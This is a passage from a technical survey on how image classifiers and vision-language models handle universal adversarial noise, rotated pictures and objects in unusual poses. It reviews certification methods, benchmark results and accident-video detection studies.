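TRADES is a form of per-image adversarial training, and DensePure removes noise from several copies of a picture and takes a majority vote on the label. These two defences appear to give the highest accuracy on altered pictures, but their figures presumably come from a different selection of networks than the other rows. The seven networks averaged 83% accuracy on clean pictures, so a loss of 11 points would leave TRADES at 72%, ten points below its reported accuracy on altered pictures.

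### Proving that no shared pattern works

Certification gives a proof that covers every pattern within the size limit, so it holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the network. An experiment can only show that the attacks someone tried have failed.

The simplest approach is to certify each picture separately, by proving that no pattern within the limit changes its label. This also rules out shared patterns, but it underestimates the classifier's accuracy against them. Suppose the pattern is a single number v between −1 and 1, and the classifier is right about picture A when 0.5 + v is positive and about picture B when 0.5 − v is positive. A value of −1 makes it fail on A and a value of 1 makes it fail on B, so neither picture can be certified separately. But no single value makes it fail on both, so its certified accuracy against a shared pattern is 50% instead of zero.

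Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, turned this idea into the first method for neural networks. It works with margins. The margin is the score of the correct label minus the score of a rival label, and the answer is right if the margin is positive for every rival. The exact margin is too complicated to analyse, so the program calculates a simpler lower bound for each picture i and rival j,

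margin ≥ aᵢⱼ · v + bᵢⱼ,

which holds for every pattern v within the limit. Per-image certification finds the worst v for each picture separately. Zeng and colleagues look for the one v that leaves the fewest pictures with positive bounds for all rivals. This is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The number of those variables depends on how many pictures and labels there are, and not on the size of the network, so existing software can solve it.

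The comparison used 100 random pictures at a time. For one network trained on handwritten digits, with a limit of 8 levels, certified accuracy was 52% with per-image certification and 63% with shared certification. For another, adversarially trained network, the figures at 32 levels were 54% and 67%. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10. With a limit of 3 levels, certified accuracy rose from 29% to 33% on one network and stayed at zero on another, because combining the individual bounds does not help when they are too loose.

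A result for 100 pictures may not hold for all others, so Zeng and colleagues also derived a statistical guarantee, which becomes stronger as the sample grows. Using 1,000 digits, they found with 90% confidence that one network's accuracy on new digits exceeds 84.7% under any universal pattern within a limit of 6 levels.

Their program calculates the bounds for each picture separately, which loses some of the advantage. Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, adjust the bounds together. Much of the looseness in the bounds comes from the rule that replaces negative results with zero. The line αz is a valid lower bound for this rule at any slope α between 0 and 1, and each neuron can have a different slope. The best slopes for proving something about picture A alone may not be the best for proving that A and B have no harmful pattern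 in common.

In one example with two digits, a result of zero or more would prove that no pattern harms both. Choosing the slopes separately gave −0.2, or −0.05 when the program combined the resulting bounds, while choosing them jointly gave a positive result. Over larger sets, the joint choice raised certified accuracy by up to 16.5 points for digits and 22 points for CIFAR-10. The joint method is slower, and Banerjee and Singh say it doesn't scale to networks trained on datasets as large as ImageNet.

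### Training a network so that the proof succeeds

Proofs of robustness usually fail on networks that were not trained for them. The usual remedy is interval training, which replaces each pixel value with a range, calculates how the ranges change through the layers, and penalises the network if the ranges of the final scores allow a wrong label to score highest. Wide ranges constrain the network too much, which reduces its accuracy on clean images.

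*Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2024) reduces this loss by exploiting the fact that the attacker applies the same pattern to every picture. A pattern that harms only one picture is of little use to such an attacker, so the patterns that matter for a given picture also harm at least one other. The paper's method, CITRUS, computes a harmful perturbation for every picture in a batch. It then trains the classifier on each picture using only small ranges around the perturbations computed for the other pictures.

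The table compares methods on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8 levels. SABR and TAPS are certified training methods that assume a separate perturbation for each picture.

| Training | Accuracy on clean pictures (%) | Certified accuracy, shared pattern (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Per-image adversarial | 87.3 | 0.0 |
| Universal adversarial | 94.3 | 0.9 |
| SABR | 52.4 | 41.6 |
| TAPS | 52.8 | 40.9 |
| CITRUS | 63.1 | 39.9 |

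CITRUS gains more than ten points in accuracy on clean pictures and loses one or two in certified accuracy. When Xu and Singh added each picture's own perturbation to the training, clean accuracy fell to 50.2% and certified accuracy hardly changed, which is good evidence that the gain comes from leaving it out. With a limit of 2 levels, CITRUS had the highest clean accuracy (83.5%) and certified accuracy (67.0%) of the certified methods. It was also the best on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with a limit of 1 level, but its clean accuracy of 35.6% and certified accuracy of 26.3% are too low for most uses.

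The method is also slow. Training on CIFAR-10 at 8 levels took 1,185 minutes, compared with 238 for SABR on the same hardware, and checking the finished network took about 11 hours.

The 0.9% for universal adversarial training is a lower bound, so an attacker can't necessarily defeat the network on the other 99.1% of pictures. Shafahi and colleagues report the same clean accuracy, 94.3%, for one version of their network, which kept 91.6% under the strongest universal pattern they found. If both figures are for the same kind of network, its true worst-case accuracy is between 0.9% and 91.6%. Part of this gap comes from loose bounds, which universal adversarial training does nothing to tighten. Another part comes from Xu and Singh measuring certified accuracy on five pictures at a time, with a different pattern allowed for each group. It is much easier to find a pattern that harms five particular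 pictures than one that harms a whole test set.

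## What turning the picture does to a classifier

A noise pattern changes every pixel value slightly. A rotation mostly keeps the values and moves them to new places, and three numbers are enough to describe the move: an angle θ and, if the picture also shifts, a distance in each direction. Engstrom and colleagues give a pixel's position relative to the centre of the picture as (u, v). After the change, the pixel is at

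u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu,
v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv,

where δu and δv are the shifts in pixels. Take the pixel at (100, 0), on the same row as the centre, and turn the picture by 30° without shifting it. The cosine of 30° is about 0.866 and the sine is 0.5, so the pixel lands at (86.6, 50). It has moved about 52 pixels, while one at (10, 0) moves only about 5. A rotation therefore displaces the edges of a picture much more than the middle.

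### Interpolation, lost corners and padding

No pixel has the position 86.6, so the program has to calculate new values, and it usually works backwards. To fill the new pixel at (87, 50), it turns that position back by 30° and arrives at about (100.3, −0.2) in the original. This point lies between four pixels, and bilinear interpolation averages them, with more weight on the closer ones. Suppose the two pixels in row 0 have the value 200 and the two in row −1 have the value 100. Row 0 gets a weight of 0.8 and row −1 gets 0.2, so the new pixel has the value 180. The sharp step from 100 to 200 in the original now has a value in between, so rotation also blurs the picture slightly. Quarter turns avoid this because they move every pixel exactly onto a pixel position.

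Rotation also pushes the corners out of the frame. In a picture 224 pixels wide, with coordinates measured from the centre, a 30° turn moves a corner from (112, 112) to about (41, 153), well past the edge at 112. The turn cuts off about 15% of a square picture's area and leaves an equal area of the frame empty. Engstrom and colleagues filled the empty area with black, and also tried mirror padding, which fills it with a reflection of the picture. Networks trained with one kind of filling did significantly worse when tested with the other, so results from experiments that fill the corners differently are hard to compare.

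To test whether the errors occur because rotation cuts off a picture's corners, researchers placed each picture on a black canvas large enough to keep all of it in view, and trained new networks on these pictures. The errors remained. On ImageNet, worst-case accuracy under rotations and shifts was 15% with the canvas and 31% without it. On CIFAR-10, it was 7% with the canvas and 3% without. Missing corners therefore cannot be the main cause. The lower ImageNet accuracy with the canvas doesn't mean that a black border does harm, because the figures come from separately trained networks.

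### Random and worst-case accuracy

Engstrom and colleagues first released their experiments in 2017 and revised them in 2019, so the networks are old. Besides ImageNet, they tested CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. On all three, the rotations went up to 30° either way and the shifts up to roughly 10% of the picture's width. The grid of 775 changes used to find the worst case combines 31 angles, two degrees apart, with five horizontal and five vertical shifts. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of ordinarily trained networks.

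| Change to the picture | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random shift | 98.6 | 88.5 | 73.2 |
| Worst of 25 shifts | 89.8 | 66.2 | 60.4 |
| One random rotation | 95.7 | 75.4 | 67.9 |
| Worst of 31 rotations | 71.0 | 24.7 | 45.0 |
| One random combination | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Worst of 775 combinations | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

Rotation lowered accuracy more than shifting did on all three collections, and the gap between random and worst-case accuracy was also much wider for rotation. On CIFAR-10, the network classified three in four randomly turned pictures correctly, but it was right at all 31 angles for only one picture in four. The random figure applies to a single photograph from a camera mounted slightly crooked, while the worst-case figure applies to an attacker who can choose the angle. A camera that sways while filming falls somewhere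 in between, because it passes through many angles and may reach one that the network gets wrong.

On MNIST, rotation and shift together do far more harm than either does alone. Accuracy was 71% under the worst rotation and 90% under the worst shift. If the two caused errors independently, about 64% of digits would be classified correctly under both tests, yet only 26% were classified correctly under every combination of rotation and shift. Many digits must therefore be classified correctly under any rotation alone or any shift alone, but misclassified when the two are combined. The same calculation for ImageNet predicts 36%, fairly close to the measured 31%, so testing rotation alone misses less there.

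### Why ten random tries beat a gradient search

An attacker can follow the gradient for rotation as well as for noise, because interpolation makes the pixel values change gradually with the angle. But on ImageNet, the 200-step gradient search by Engstrom and colleagues lowered accuracy hardly more than a single random change did, whereas ten random tries lowered it to 48%. On CIFAR-10, the search lowered accuracy slightly less than a single random change did, and ten random tries lowered it to 20%.

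Plots of the loss against the angle and the shift show why gradient search fails. They have many low peaks, and the search climbs the nearest one and stays there. For example, a search that starts at 5° might settle on a small peak at 8° that does not change the label, and never reach a high one at −20°. On MNIST there are fewer peaks but also large flat areas, where the gradient gives hardly any direction. Earlier researchers had found that gradient searches consistently reach a high loss when they adjust noise instead, with a separate number for every pixel value.

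Random tries do not depend on the shape of the loss. If a share p of the allowed changes fools the classifier on a picture, ten independent tries succeed with probability

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

If a share p of the possible changes makes the classifier fail on a picture, the chance that ten random tries include at least one of them is just under 10% for p = 1%, about 40% for p = 5% and 89% for p = 20%. In the experiments, most pictures had only a small share of harmful changes, but a sizeable minority failed under 20% or more of all the changes tested. Ten tries find most of these vulnerable pictures but miss most of the others, which is why testing the full grid of 775 changes lowered ImageNet accuracy further, from 48% to 31%.

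The same formula shows how unevenly the errors are spread across pictures. A single random change made the ImageNet network wrong 37% of the time. If every picture had this same risk, the network would classify only about 1% of them correctly on all ten tries. It actually did so for 48%, so some pictures fail very easily, including the 24% that it got wrong before any change, while others hardly ever fail.

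The harmful angles also don't form a single continuous range. Engstrom and colleagues marked them for 50 pictures from each collection and found separate stretches, with angles in between at which the network was right. Part of this irregularity may come from interpolation, since each angle blends neighbouring pixels differently. A classifier can be right at 10° and 20° but wrong at 14°, so testing only the two extreme angles is not enough. Even the grid leaves gaps of two degrees, so the worst-case accuracy over every possible angle may be lower than the figures in the table.

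### Newer image encoders

Encoders trained on far larger collections might cope better with rotation because they have seen more turned pictures. Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, tested this on ImageNet. They turned each picture by a random multiple of 45° from the full circle and compared the convolutional network ResNet-50, a vision transformer (ViT) and CLIP. As a control, they also turned the cropped pictures back by exactly the right angle, which leaves only the damage from cropping and interpolation. The table gives accuracy in percent.

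| Classifier | Upright | Randomly turned | Turned and then turned back |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.3 | 49.0 | 70.8 |
| ViT | 79.4 | 58.8 | 77.4 |
| CLIP | 77.1 | 67.0 | 75.3 |

The control confirms the result of the black-canvas test. Cropping accounted for about two points of the loss, and the orientation itself accounted for the rest. CLIP lost ten points, less than half as much as either of the others. A plausible reason is that it was trained on varied pictures from the web, though its training method also differs from that of the other two.

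These averages slightly overstate accuracy on turned pictures, because one of the eight angles leaves the picture upright. If the eight angles are equally common, accuracy on the turned pictures alone is about 46% for ResNet-50, 56% for ViT and 66% for CLIP. The averages are also for randomly chosen angles, so accuracy would be lower if the worst angle were chosen for each picture.

DINOv2, an encoder that learns from pictures without labels or captions, is also sensitive to rotation. *What DINO saw* (2026) reports a test on segmentation, which means assigning a label to every part of a picture. The researchers trained a simple linear classifier on DINOv2's output and scored how well its regions overlapped with the correct ones, where 1 is perfect. The score was 0.76 for upright pictures and 0.46 after a quarter turn, even though the researchers turned the encoder's output back before scoring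 it. Cropping and interpolation can't explain the drop, since a quarter turn involves neither. Sliding the picture sideways, with the part that left one edge reappearing at the other, had almost no effect.

One comparison in the same test suggests a possible cause. A vision transformer normally adds a code to each patch of the picture to mark its position. A variant called NoPE, the usual abbreviation for "no positional encoding", fell just as far, from 0.76 to 0.44. If it really has no position codes, moving the patches around cannot cause the drop, so the cause must be inside the patches, each of which now lies on its side. Convolutional filters that respond to horizontal edges and miss vertical ones have a similar problem.

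Large encoders also show a gap between random and worst-case results, at least for shifts. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) simulated a slight camera movement by moving the crop window within a larger picture. With a shift size of nine pixels, DINOv2 kept the same label, correct or not, 96% of the time under random shifts and 84% under the worst shift. For OpenCLIP, a public version of CLIP, the figures were 91% and 65%. The transformer described in *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) withstood realistic shifts better than the other transformers it was compared with.

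The most recent evidence comes from a different task, working out where each camera stood from several photographs of a scene. In *Which Way Is Up?* (2026), turning three of twelve photographs sideways lowered the accuracy of every model tested. On a scale from 0 to 1, Depth Anything 3 lost 0.36 and VGGT-Ω lost 0.03. Most of the errors were in the positions of the cameras whose photographs were sideways. These results don't measure how well models name objects, but the twelvefold difference between models is a good reason not to treat sensitivity to rotation as a fixed property of current networks.

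### Asking a model for the angle

Vision-language models can also be tested by asking them how a picture has been turned. *RotBench* (August 2025) does this with 350 photographs, leaving out pictures that look much the same whichever way up they are, such as a simple tabletop seen from above. It turns each photograph anticlockwise by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° and asks the model to choose among the four angles. People who answered the same questions for a smaller set of 50 pictures were right more than 97% of the time.

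Even GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably tell a 90° rotation from a 270° one. On the larger set, GPT-4o correctly identified the rotation of 99% of upright pictures, 93% of upside-down ones, 69% of those at 90° and 19% of those at 270°. A model that recognised every sideways picture but chose between 90° and 270° at random would get 50% at both angles. GPT-4o averaged 44% across the two, so it seems to have recognised most of these pictures as sideways but classified them as 90° more often than 270°.

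Extra training on the task did not fix this. Accuracy on upside-down pictures rose substantially, but whenever a model improved at 90°, it got worse at 270°, and vice versa. Captions, depth maps and other added information gave small and inconsistent gains.

Naming the angle of a rotated photograph takes two steps that naming the object does not. When a photograph of a standing person is turned 90° anticlockwise, the person's head points left. The model has to notice which way the head points and work out which rotation would produce that.

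Newer models have replaced those tested in *RotBench*, and at least some related questions are easy for them. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) showed models two pictures and asked whether turning the first could produce the second. Half of the pairs showed different things, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Photographs | Sketches | Handwritten characters |
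|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.5 | 92.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.7 | 86.5 | 76.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 77.7 | 57.3 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.4 | 52.3 | 50.7 |

The characters came from 50 scripts, many of them rare, and were rotated by 10° to 90°. The photographs and sketches were rotated by 90°, 180° or 270°, so the columns are not strictly comparable. Even so, nine people who tried a sample of the character pairs made no mistakes. GPT-5.2 almost solved the task for photographs but was well short of human performance on characters.

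Most of the models' errors were "no" answers to pairs that did match. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, this was partly due to a bias toward answering "no". When Qiu and colleagues asked it to choose between two statements instead, its accuracy on printed letters rose from 53% to 90%. Its accuracy on the handwritten characters rose only from 52% to 65%, because it now accepted many pairs that did not match. The wording hardly affected Gemini's accuracy.

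Estimating how far an object has turned remains harder than detecting that it has turned. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), GPT-5.4 correctly detected whether an object had turned between two pictures 98% of the time but gave the exact angle less than 40% of the time. The objects turned about a vertical axis, as on a turntable, so the second picture could show a different side.

Predicting the result of a turn is harder still, at least for the smaller open models tested in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*. Six of the nine models read more than 93% of short strings in both the original and the turned picture, but none of the nine predicted more than about 6% of the turned strings from the original. The strings used characters that become other valid characters when turned upside down, as 6 becomes 9, so the test does not measure how well models read upside-down text. The models also did badly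 when given the strings as plain text, which suggests that vision is not the only obstacle.

### What the encoder knows about the angle

When a vision-language model gets an image's angle wrong, the error could come from the image encoder or from the language model that processes the encoder's output. Several researchers had blamed the encoder, because CLIP and similar encoders are trained on captions that rarely mention orientation.

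In *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026) tested this explanation on LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and two older versions of LLaVA. They rotated a photograph of a dog in steps of one degree, showed each copy alongside the original and asked how far it had been rotated. LLaVA-OneVision answered "90°" 149 times out of 180, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so 142 times out of 180.

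The researchers then used weighted sums of the numbers the encoder had produced for the same pictures to predict the sine and cosine of the angle, so that 359° and 1° would count as close together. They fitted the weights on 80% of the copies and tested them on the rest. The average error was below 3° for every picture, and below 1° for most of the pictures they used with LLaVA-OneVision. The encoder's output had preserved the angle almost perfectly, although the complete model kept outputting "90°".

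Gopinath and colleagues tested the weights on the same photographs they had fitted them to, often at angles only a degree from one used in the fitting. The experiment shows that the encoder's output changes steadily as a given picture turns, but a language model would need a rule that works for new pictures.

Qiu and colleagues came closer to testing such a rule. They trained a linear classifier to read the angle from the encoder's output for a character and its rotated copy, then tested it on new scripts. The classifier chose among nine angles from 10° to 90°, so guessing would give 11% accuracy. Across four encoders, its accuracy ranged from 78% to 93%. It scored 83% with the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while the complete model scored 51% on the simpler yes-or-no question about the same characters. The comparison is not quite fair, because the linear classifier was trained for its task and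 the language model was not.

In their most convincing experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained only the language model and left the encoder unchanged. They used 3,729 sketches with plain descriptions, such as "a sketch of a dog", that never mentioned rotation. The model's accuracy at recognising turned sketches rose from 56% to 91%, so the encoder must already have supplied enough information. The result also weakens their conclusion that the limitation is fundamental, because a small amount of ordinary training removed most of it, at least for sketches.

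It is less clear why language models fail to use the information without such training. Gopinath and colleagues point out that it is spread very thinly. They had to replace at least 540,000 of the roughly 3.4 million numbers in LLaVA-OneVision's encoding of a picture to make their weighted sum give a wrong angle. This alone is a weak explanation, since the weighted sum gives the right angle from the same numbers without difficulty. The encoder layer that supplies the language model may also matter. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) reports that in most encoders the information needed to compare turned scenes is well represented in the early and middle layers and lost towards the end. DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2, was an exception.

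A label should stay the same when the picture is turned, so a classifier gains nothing from an encoder that preserves the angle. But if an encoder's output did not change at all under rotation, the angle would be impossible to read from it. Among the four encoders that Qiu and colleagues tested, DINOv2 produced the output that changed most as a character turned, and the linear classifier read the angle most accurately from that output. Such an encoder is useful for a question about orientation, but the part that assigns the label has to learn to ignore the change.

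Qiu and colleagues also asked the models to name the object in the pictures, and every model was right at least 94% of the time, even for sketches. However, the models chose from only seven objects, and each question showed the upright picture next to the turned one, so a model could answer correctly without recognising the turned copy. The scores are therefore not strong evidence that current models recognise turned objects.

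## Overturned cars and other objects in unusual poses

When a car overturns, its outline rotates in the image and its roof or underside may become visible, but the road and sky do not rotate. How well experiments on rotated images predict a classifier's behaviour at an accident therefore depends on how the car is lying and where the camera is.

### What the camera sees

Three angles describe an object's pose. Yaw turns a car to the left or right on the road, pitch tips its nose up or down, and roll tips it to one side. A car on its roof has usually rolled by 180°, and a truck on its side has rolled by 90°.

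Apart from the background and the lighting, the image of a car on its roof is close to an in-plane rotation of an ordinary image of a car. If the camera is behind the car, at about the car's height, the axis of the roll points at the camera, so the car's image turns by 180° in the plane of the picture. If the camera is to the side, the roll brings the far side of the car round to face it, upside down, and an ordinary photograph of that side would look the same after a 180° turn. The underbody is visible only if the camera is higher than the car's upturned floor, and from a distance it is a thin strip.

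A truck on its side looks different depending on the viewing angle. From directly behind, its rear doors appear turned by 90°, which is again an in-plane rotation. But if the truck lies across the road, approaching drivers see its roof or underside. The roof of a cargo box is mostly a plain rectangle, without the wheels, windows and lights that distinguish a truck from a wall.

Training sets contain few photographs of objects in unusual poses because people rarely take them. Most people photograph a bus from the ground, with its wheels on the road. Azulay and Weiss called this tendency the photographer's bias. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) make the same point in *Strike (with) a Pose* about ImageNet and COCO, whose pictures reflect the taste of the people who took them.

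### Rendered objects in random poses

Photographing thousands of overturned fire engines is impractical, so researchers render them by computer. Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 three-dimensional models and kept the best 30, 20 of vehicles and 10 of street objects such as traffic lights. They rendered each object on a plain grey background. When the images showed each object from 36 ordinary viewpoints, the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3 classified 83% of them correctly, compared with 77% of real ImageNet photographs, so the renderings were evidently realistic enough.

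The program then gave each object a random yaw, pitch and roll and a random position within the camera's view. Inception-v3 classified the median object correctly in only 3.09% of these poses. Changing the lighting made little difference.

The 3.09% figure overstates the effect of rotation because the random positions also changed the object's distance, and most of the correct answers came when the object was close to the camera. People would probably also fail to recognize objects in some of the poses, such as a distant truck seen from directly below.

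In another experiment, Alcorn and colleagues took 100 poses of each object, all of which the classifier had got right, and changed the six values that define a pose one at a time. They tried 100 random replacements for each value, and recorded how often the classifier's answer became wrong and the smallest change that caused an error. The table gives medians.

| What changed | Changes that caused an error (%) | Smallest harmful change found |
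|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 42 | 2.0 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49 | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance | 81 | 5.4% of the object's area in the picture |
| Yaw | 69 | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83 | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81 | 9.17° |

Rotation about a single axis was enough to cause an error most of the time, even when the classifier had recognised the starting pose. Each angle in the last column is the smallest turn that caused an error among 100 tried, and other turns of the same size may have been harmless. Distance mattered about as much as pitch and roll, so the 3.09% does not measure the effect of rotation alone.

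The wrong answers varied widely. Across the 30 objects, Inception-v3 gave 990 of its 1,000 possible labels. For the median object, it gave 240 different wrong labels with a confidence above 0.7. Its confidence was usually lower when it was wrong, typically 0.21 compared with 0.41 for correct answers, so low confidence would be a useful but unreliable sign of an error.

Alcorn and colleagues also tested whether poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with a confidence of at least 0.9 would fool other networks. AlexNet failed on 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 on 99.4%. AlexNet's rate is weak evidence of a shared weakness, because it also failed on 99.67% of random poses. When AlexNet was wrong, it gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 only 10% of the time. The object detector YOLOv3, which was trained on COCO instead of ImageNet, failed on 75.5% of the poses for the 13 objects that both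 datasets include. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often YOLOv3 fails on random poses.

Training AlexNet on such poses greatly reduced its errors on the objects used in training, but only slightly reduced them on other objects. After it was trained on both ImageNet and misclassified poses of the 30 objects, its error rate on new random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. For seven other objects from the same categories, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. AlexNet had apparently learned what these 30 objects look like from all sides. Learning to recognize any fire engine from below would require training on many different fire engines.

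These failures may occur because the training pictures lack such poses. The networks may also be fragile even near poses they know, as the errors after turns of 8° to 10° suggest. Both causes probably contribute. Either should have less effect on objects that look much the same from every side, and Inception-v3 was indeed far more accurate on ball-like objects.

### Angle, background and distance

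Newer networks do much better. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022) tested 38 of them on 17 objects, including a jeep, a fire engine and a garbage truck. It turned each object from upright about one axis at a time, keeping the object's size fixed. Accuracy fell by an average of 29.5 points compared with nearly upright objects, with drops ranging from 14.5 to 45.5 points. The results depended on the amount of training data but little on the network's design. The best network, a large version of EfficientNet, was trained on 300 million images.

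Even this network made mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. It mistook a tank rotated by 90° for a shield, and a cannon for a harp or a guillotine. It recognised a forklift in every orientation.

When the rotation could reveal other sides of the object, every network was least accurate at 90°. This fits the geometry of overturned vehicles, since a truck on its side has rolled by 90° and a car on its roof by 180°. On average, though, objects rotated this way were only slightly harder to classify than objects rotated in the image plane. Exposing normally hidden surfaces apparently adds less difficulty than one might expect, at least for objects that rotate about one axis.

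Abbas and Deny also compared pictures rotated as a whole with pictures in which only the object was turned and the background stayed upright, as in an accident scene. The weaker networks did better with the upright background, presumably because it gave them familiar features to use. The best networks did worse with it, and their accuracy on turned objects rose when the researchers removed the natural backgrounds. These networks seem to use the background to interpret the object, so an upright road conflicts with an upside-down jeep. For a strong classifier, tests on whole rotated pictures may therefore overstate its accuracy on accident scenes.

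Overturned vehicles can also be far away. When Abbas and Deny turned objects about all three axes and changed their size as well, accuracy was between 24.5 and 78.2 points lower than for ordinary upright objects. A simple rule predicted most of these results,

P(right when turned and rescaled) ≈ P(right when turned) × P(right when rescaled).

A network that correctly classifies 80% of turned objects and 70% of rescaled ones should correctly classify 56% (0.8 × 0.7) of objects that are both turned and rescaled. Each additional difficulty lowers accuracy further, so a test that varies only one of them will underestimate the errors on a real road.

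All of these pictures were computer-generated. On real objects that people filmed while walking around them, the 38 networks were only 5.2 points less accurate than on ordinary photographs, and four of them had nearly the same accuracy on both. But someone who walks around a chair films its back and sides and rarely its underside, so this experiment provides little evidence about overturned objects.

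### People and machines on the same pictures

A drop in accuracy matters less if people find the same pictures hard. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, tested this with drawings of 51 objects without a background. People and models chose between two labels for each picture, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and another twelve saw it for 150 milliseconds. Flickering noise followed each picture to interrupt further processing in the brain. All 24 people then repeated the test without a time limit. The table gives accuracy in percent.

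| Who or what answered | Upright | Turned |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2 | 45.8 |

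With enough time, people recognised turned objects as well as upright ones, taking two seconds on average. With only 40 milliseconds, they did about as badly as the vision networks. If a network recognises a share k of the objects and guesses the rest with a 50% chance of being right, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, so an accuracy of 67.1% means that it recognises only about 34% of the objects.

The test was somewhat unfair to the networks. Ollikka and colleagues used EfficientNet to choose the pictures, and it had misclassified 45 of the 96 turned objects. For those 45, the wrong label offered was the one EfficientNet had given. The five other networks scored 54.2% on these pictures and 80.0% on the turned objects that EfficientNet had got right. EfficientNet fails on only about 14.5% of unusual poses. With difficult pictures in that proportion, the networks would have averaged about 76%.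 People were almost always right on both sets, so the gap between people and the networks is real, but smaller than the scores in the table imply.

Ollikka and colleagues suspect that people need the extra time because signals travel back and forth between areas of the brain. In the first 80 milliseconds or so, information mostly moves in one direction, as it does through the layers of a vision network. Between 40 and 150 milliseconds, when the return signals begin, accuracy on turned objects rose by 19 points. But people may simply be collecting more evidence from a noisy signal, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

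The networks tended to fail on the same pictures as each other, but people who saw the pictures for 40 milliseconds tended to fail on different ones. All five networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its thin legs resemble matches, while most people saw that the overall shape was wrong. Jellyfish were hard for people, who could mistake them for lampshades, but easy for the networks, which could use the fine pattern on the surface.

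Gemini's result matters most for current systems, because it matched people with unlimited time. A model can evidently do well on unusual poses without being specially designed for them, or at least without any such design that Google has described. One possible explanation is that a vision-language model can use the two labels while it processes the picture, as a person can, whereas a vision network only compares the two scores it would have computed anyway. This can't be the whole explanation, because Claude is also a vision-language model and did no better than the vision networks. Differences in training data are another obvious possibility.

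### Tests of later models

All of these vision-language models are now old, and tests of their successors mostly measure something other than whether they can name an object. *Rotated, but How Far?*, for example, tests whether models can tell how far an object has turned. *Seeing Isn't Orienting* (2026) tested 24 models on the orientation of objects. Most did poorly, especially on detailed questions, but a model can fail such questions and still name the object correctly.

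*Seeing Across Views* (2025) comes closer to a practical task by asking about the positions of things in scenes with robots, seen from several cameras. Turning the fixed cameras' pictures upside down lowered GPT-5's score by 18.7 points, to 37.7%. GPT-4o lost only 2.5 points, but its score was already below 28% and had little room to fall. A small drop can therefore mean either that a model is robust to rotation or that it could not do the task even with upright pictures.

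In *AdvDreamer Unveils*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024) developed a method that starts from a single photograph and searches for a three-dimensional change to the object that misleads vision-language models. They reproduced some of these changes with real objects, and the models still failed. Averages over random poses, like those for Gemini above, do not rule out failures in poses that an attacker chooses.

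### Detectors in accident videos

Real accidents involve motion blur, debris and vehicles that partly hide each other, none of which appears in drawings on a grey background. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Abductive Ego-View Accident Video Understanding for Safe Driving Perception*, collected 11,727 accident videos from cameras inside vehicles. Volunteers checked and corrected the boxes around road users in about 463,000 frames, which the researchers used to test 11 object detectors.

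Fang and colleagues trained one version of each detector without any frames from the accidents. DiffusionDet, the best of these, had a mean average precision of 70.1% on frames from before the accident and 66.0% on frames from the accident. YOLOv5s scored 66.0% and 63.6%. The researchers write that every detector did worse on accident frames, but in this comparison CornerNet did two points better. The other ten lost between 0.2 and 4.7 points.

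Including accident frames in training raised DiffusionDet's precision on such frames from 66.0% to 71.8% and YOLOv5s's from 63.6% to 74.3%. Some of this gain may come simply from having more training images.

These losses are small compared with those on rendered objects, but most vehicles in an accident frame are upright and undamaged. Without training on accidents, DiffusionDet still had a precision of 90.8% for cars on accident frames, compared with 49.3% for motorcycles and 47.4% for cyclists. If one car in a hundred is on its roof, a detector could miss every overturned car and lose only about one percentage point.

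The examples that Fang and colleagues show are more informative, though they don't measure how often the errors occur. Four detectors all missed a pedestrian in a distorted posture and, in another scene, a cyclist. Detectors also labelled cars and buses as trucks. The researchers attribute the errors to distorted poses and to sudden changes in size as vehicles come close, but they did not separate the two causes. Missing a pedestrian is more serious than labelling a bus as a truck, because a vehicle can still brake for the mislabelled bus but may not brake at all for a pedestrian it hasn't detected.

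*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) mentions an overturned truck as something a detector might miss. Its dataset contains 1,500 street scenes with nearly 6,000 unusual objects, and the best ordinary detector reached an average recall of 12.8%. But more than 90% of the objects belong to categories the detectors had never learned, such as dogs and traffic barriers. The low score therefore mainly reflects unfamiliar categories and does not measure how well detectors handle overturned vehicles.

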